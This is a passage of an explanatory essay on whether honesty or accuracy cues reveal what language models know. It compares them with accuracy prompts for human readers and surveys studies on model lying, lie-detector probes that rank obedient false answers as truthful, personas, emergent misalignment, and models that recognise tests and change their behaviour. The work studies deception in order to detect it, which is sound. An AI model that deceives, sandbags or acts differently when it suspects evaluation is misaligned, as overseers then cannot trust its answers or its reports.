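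False statements may also be more like habits than parts of a plan to deceive. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. Training on true reasoning usually had nearly the same effects on their later behaviour. Even when the false statements contradicted what the models knew, the training made them only slightly more dishonest about unrelated subjects. A general appeal for honesty may not change a habit that is limited to one subject, even if the model still knows the truth. This would fit the 8B Qwen model's poor response to its instruction.

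MASK avoids some of this difficulty because it tests what each model believes before counting any answer as a lie. But it has to treat a consistent answer to a neutral question as the belief, and a censored model can give the same false answer every time it is asked neutrally. MASK would classify such a model as honest but mistaken. Casademunt and colleagues could show that their models knew more only because some of the answers were true and because other methods brought out facts that plain questions did not.

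## Where does the comparison between readers and models break down?

When an accuracy prompt improves what people share, the improvement suggests they could already recognise much of the false news and preferred not to spread it. The same improvement in a language model is weaker evidence on both points, because developers train models to do what a prompt asks, a model can take on many different characters, and some models can detect that a prompt is probably a test. Researchers can reuse much of the experimental design with models, but they often can't explain the result in the same way.

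### Two kinds of attention

The limited-attention model assumes that people overlook accuracy because they can consider only a few things at once. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, "attention" is a calculation over text. To update a token's activations, the network gives each token so far a score, s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

Weight of a token = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the tokens)

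Tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 changes the weights to 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The new token reduces the others' weights whether it belongs to an accuracy prompt or a remark about the weather. Each layer also does many of these calculations in parallel, so one calculation can draw on a headline's emotional wording while another draws on its claim.

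Irrelevant text can still distract a model, as tests with random words added to the questions showed. But a better answer after a cue doesn't show that the model had overlooked accuracy before. The cue may instead have clarified the task, for example by suggesting a more careful role, as Jiang and colleagues' accuracy prompt may have done.

### Obedience and concern for truth

People can ignore an accuracy prompt, and most of those who saw the advertisements on Facebook seem to have done so. Training rewards a model for following instructions, so its compliance with an accuracy prompt is weak evidence that it generally prefers truth.

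Gemma 3 27B complied with an instruction to give false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly with no earlier text, but only 11.8% after a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day". If a model gives both true and false answers on request, obedience explains both. Better evidence of a preference for truth would be a model that keeps giving true answers under pressure to give false ones. Even then, a weak model may fail to lie only because it follows instructions badly.

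The standard prompt for human readers asks only for their opinion of one headline and doesn't tell them to be accurate. Researchers could do the same with a model by having it rate a neutral headline first, although the model might still infer what the user wants.

Obedience to instructions also skews the probes that researchers use to look for truth inside a model. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked sums such as 7 + 6 and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. In Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the nine existing probes they tested had an AUROC of 0.17 or less, meaning they usually ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. An eighth scored 0.39. The ninth scored 0.96, but it ranked false answers above true ones in other tests.

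The researchers then trained a new probe on ordinary facts and on questions whose prompts required the wrong answer. Obedient answers to those questions were false, so the probe could not succeed by detecting obedience. The new probe scored 1.0 on the formatting test.

### Where a model's falsehoods come from

Someone sharing false news may be weighing accuracy against likes or loyalty to a party. A model's false statements can have quite different causes.

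*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author and the assistant that users talk to, such as Claude, to a character. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. A cue can correct the first kind of mistake by changing the character, but it can correct the second only if further reasoning or an outside source supplies the right figure.

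Training can also directly reward a model for saying something false. For example, a developer who wants a model to keep its instructions private might reward it for saying that it doesn't know them. Marks and his co-authors would rather train it to say that it can't reveal them, because they expect that training it to give the false reply would make it more willing to lie. Training for users' approval raises a similar problem, since a model can earn approval by agreeing with users' mistakes.

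Models sometimes give false answers because their instructions conflict. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a prompt containing a question about viruses, a claim that the correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so it was hardly trying to deceive anyone. An honesty cue that produced the right letter would have weakened a refusal rather than corrected a deception.

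These possibilities make it hard to infer a model's beliefs from its output. Smith and his co-authors point out that we can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. A model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. People's stated reasons for sharing a headline may be unreliable, but researchers at least start with a reasonable list of motives.

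### One model, many speakers

Another view is that a truthfulness cue may work by making a model more likely to predict the words of a truthful speaker. Models learn from text written by scientists, conspiracy theorists and novelists, and predicting their words requires some representation of who is speaking.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group truthful sources together because the sources' writing shares features. They tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, on questions from TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning on true answers to some questions raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not produce the improvement, so practice at answering questions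 can't explain it.

The researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could score higher just by learning to reject the premise. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges rated 54% of answers truthful before fine-tuning and 59% after, a difference well within the margin of error.

Changing the speaker a model imitates can still bring out knowledge it has. Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny model from scratch on arithmetic problems answered by imaginary authors, some of whom consistently used the wrong meaning of a symbol. They then probed the model for both possible answers just before it replied. Whichever author the model was imitating, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, far more often than they recovered answers to an unrelated operation. The model had apparently computed both answers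 and used the author's identity to choose between them.

If larger models work this way, a cue reveals knowledge by changing the model's role, and in that role the model states something it already contained. The change is merely a performance only if the model sounds more truthful without getting better at separating true claims from false ones. The new role doesn't have to be an especially honest one, since unrelated chat examples also brought out many of the facts that a censored model had withheld.

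Recent experiments support this reply. They show that a role often changes a model's answers without removing its internal information about which answers are true. Von Klinski and colleagues gave models roles such as a medieval physician or a flat-earther, then collected false answers to questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. They placed the true and false answers after the same role instruction, so a probe could not use the role to tell them apart. In Llama 3.3 70B, their new probe still ranked the true answers higher, with an average AUROC of 0.976.

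In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the roles of historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They looked at claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the identity every time, but it barely changed how the model's activations represented these claims.

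Training had a range of effects. The table shows how far each method moved false claims towards "true" on a probe's scale, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. It also shows how often the model defended such a claim when challenged and how often it reasoned from the claim in a later answer:

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Move towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
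|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways. The comparison with the other rows is imprecise because this row used different false claims, and the largest shift was for denials of historical atrocities. Still, a shallow role seems to leave most of the model's knowledge in place, while some training changes what the model treats as true. An accuracy cue is more likely to recover the truth when the model is only playing a shallow role.

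However, activations that show which role a model is playing don't reliably show whether it is lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that claimed not to know answers they had been shown to know. The directions in the activations that separated deceptive from honest roles mainly tracked the wording of the reply. In Llama, these directions were no better than random ones at separating lies from honest replies when both read "I do not know the answer".

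The team built another direction by writing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could. This direction separated the lies from the identically worded honest denials in two models, did so narrowly in a third, and failed to in a fourth. Knowledge and role therefore seem partly separable inside some models, but the lies and honest denials answered different questions, which may explain some of the result.

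### Does one false habit make a dishonest model?

If a cue selects a kind of speaker, then training on falsehoods should select a less honest speaker. The previous section's experiment, which trained models on their own false reasoning, directly tests this. Researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer bloggers' gender from their writing and commit to an answer. It was wrong about 29% of 400 posts.

Researchers trained some copies of a model on reasoning that reached the right answer and others on reasoning that reached the wrong one. In another version, they changed only the final word of reasoning that had reached the right answer. They tested the models on questions about subjects that China censors. Training changed the models' answers by the same amount whether the examples were true or false.

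One objection is that the model may not have known its answers were wrong, and so was learning to make mistakes rather than to lie. The researchers therefore selected answers that argued persuasively for the wrong gender. A probe could recover the true gender from the model's activations in 74% of these cases. Training on these answers slightly increased official Chinese framing in the censorship test but had no effect on lying under pressure in MASK. Telling the model that it was playing a deceiver made no consistent difference.

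This seems to conflict with the sharp fall in truthfulness that Joshi and colleagues produced, and with emergent misalignment, but the examples may have suggested different things about the speaker. Someone who repeats one popular myth probably believes others, and someone who gives dangerous medical advice may be malicious, but an honest person can easily misjudge a blogger's gender. Models may generalise mainly from what an answer suggests about its author, and little from whether it is false.

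### When a cue looks like a test

People in a survey may guess what the researchers want, but telling them the hypothesis has usually made little difference to their answers. Models may respond more strongly than people do when a prompt resembles a test, and a request to be honest could itself make the prompt resemble one.

Smith and his co-authors showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK, a benchmark designed to elicit lies from models, and asked it to name the writer's most likely job. It very often named an AI safety researcher or another AI researcher or engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. It also rated most of the MASK prompts as implausible real instructions. The question may have led the model to pick up signs of artificiality that it would otherwise have missed, so these results don't establish that it classifies the prompts as likely tests whenever it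 answers them.

Role-play complicates what counts as a lie in such a test. In one prompt, the model played a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini began its reply by describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. An honesty cue that changes this reply may have stopped the model from writing fiction, with no deception to correct.

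Newer models have made the problem more pressing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how a response will be graded or rewarded. It cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take the model's awareness of evaluations into account. Apollo, an organisation that tested the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, according to the AI policy publication Transformer.

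Suppose the cue "be completely honest" halves the number of false answers in a laboratory test because the model answers more accurately when a prompt suggests that someone will check. The effect could be smaller in ordinary use, where nothing else suggests a check. Researchers can look for this difference by placing the cue in realistic tasks as well as obvious tests, and by adding a control prompt that mentions grading but not honesty.

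### Cues in a long conversation

An accuracy prompt's effect on people fades as they move on to other things. A model can use the prompt when generating every new token, as long as the software keeps it in the input text, though later text can outweigh it.

Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B's answers at several points during conversations. In one conversation, the assistant talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Gemma's score on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its score on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Its internal representation of the chakra claims also reversed within a few turns, even when measured with a probe that the researchers had trained to withstand the opposite-day instruction.

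The researchers had replayed these conversations to the model, which had not written them. The effect was much the same when Gemma took part in a similar conversation itself. Science fiction stories, which made the pretence explicit, had a much smaller effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with each speaker's turn, which fits a change of role better than a lasting change of belief.

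The finding by Lampinen and colleagues is also a reason not to rely on the persona experiments that found little internal change, because those used a single prompt or a brief exchange. A long conversation may have a deeper effect, or the results may differ because of the subjects, since consciousness is less settled than whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues did not test an accuracy cue, but if recent turns can reverse how a model represents a claim, a reminder just before an important question is safer than one at the start.

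### A thousand answers are not a thousand people

A survey of 1,000 people samples 1,000 sets of beliefs, habits and motives, whereas 1,000 answers from one model to one prompt come from a single set of parameters and differ only because the software picks tokens partly at random. At a temperature of zero, the answers should be nearly identical. Collecting more answers gives a better estimate of how this model responds to this prompt, but not of how another model would respond.

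To estimate the average effect of a cue across models and wordings, researchers have to count all the sources of variation. If they test every wording on every model, then roughly:

(Standard error)² = M²/m + W²/k + S²

Here M is how much the effect varies between models, W is how much it varies between wordings, and S is the error from random sampling. The number of models is m and the number of wordings is k. Suppose M is 5 percentage points and W is 4. With 1,000 answers for each condition, about half of them true, S is about 2.2 points:

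| Design | Answers per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one wording | 1,000 | 6.8 points |
| One model, one wording | 10,000 | 6.4 points |
| Ten models, ten wordings | 1,000 | 3.0 points |

Spreading the same number of answers over more models and wordings cuts the error by more than half, while collecting ten times as many answers from the same models and wordings barely reduces it. The real gain could be smaller, because models from one company, or trained on similar text, are not independent.

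Giving a model 1,000 different identities makes its replies vary more, but they still reflect one model's idea of how various people talk. Sturgeon and colleagues' results also suggest that most of these imagined people would know the same facts, whereas real readers differ in what they know.

Models have one advantage over people as subjects. Researchers can give a model the same item with and without an accuracy prompt, in separate conversations that share no memory, and directly measure the prompt's effect on that item. Once a person has seen the prompt, researchers can't find out how that person would have responded without it.

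### Experimental designs that carry over

Tests of models, like tests of people, need both true and false items, but the items also need to match in wording. Al Zami and colleagues found that, in Llama's answers about hazardous subjects, flagging every claim of ignorance would distinguish lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916. A cue that discouraged the model from saying "I don't know" could therefore appear to reduce lying while also discouraging honest admissions of ignorance. Including questions that the model can't answer would expose this.

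Neutral control prompts can also be used with models. Sturgeon and colleagues gave models a series of biographical facts that hinted at a historical figure, and compared them with neutral facts of the same length and with facts shuffled from other people's lives. The controls did not reproduce the main effect. Researchers testing an accuracy cue could add a second control, an equally firm instruction about something else, such as spelling. This would show how much of the improvement comes from giving the model any strict instruction.

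The human experiments also measured what people believed separately from what they would share. Researchers can do roughly the same with models by continuing the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues placed a false claim in the model's own earlier reply, then challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it. A model playing a character could state the claim fluently and abandon it a moment later.

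In conversation, though, both measures consist of the model's statements. Smith and his co-authors suggest that agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, may give clearer evidence because their actions can contradict their statements. Researchers could ask an agent which of several sources are reliable, then have fresh copies write reports from the same sources, with and without an accuracy cue. If the first copy rates a source as unreliable and the fresh copies use it only when the cue is missing, the cue has changed whether the model applies a judgement it could already make.
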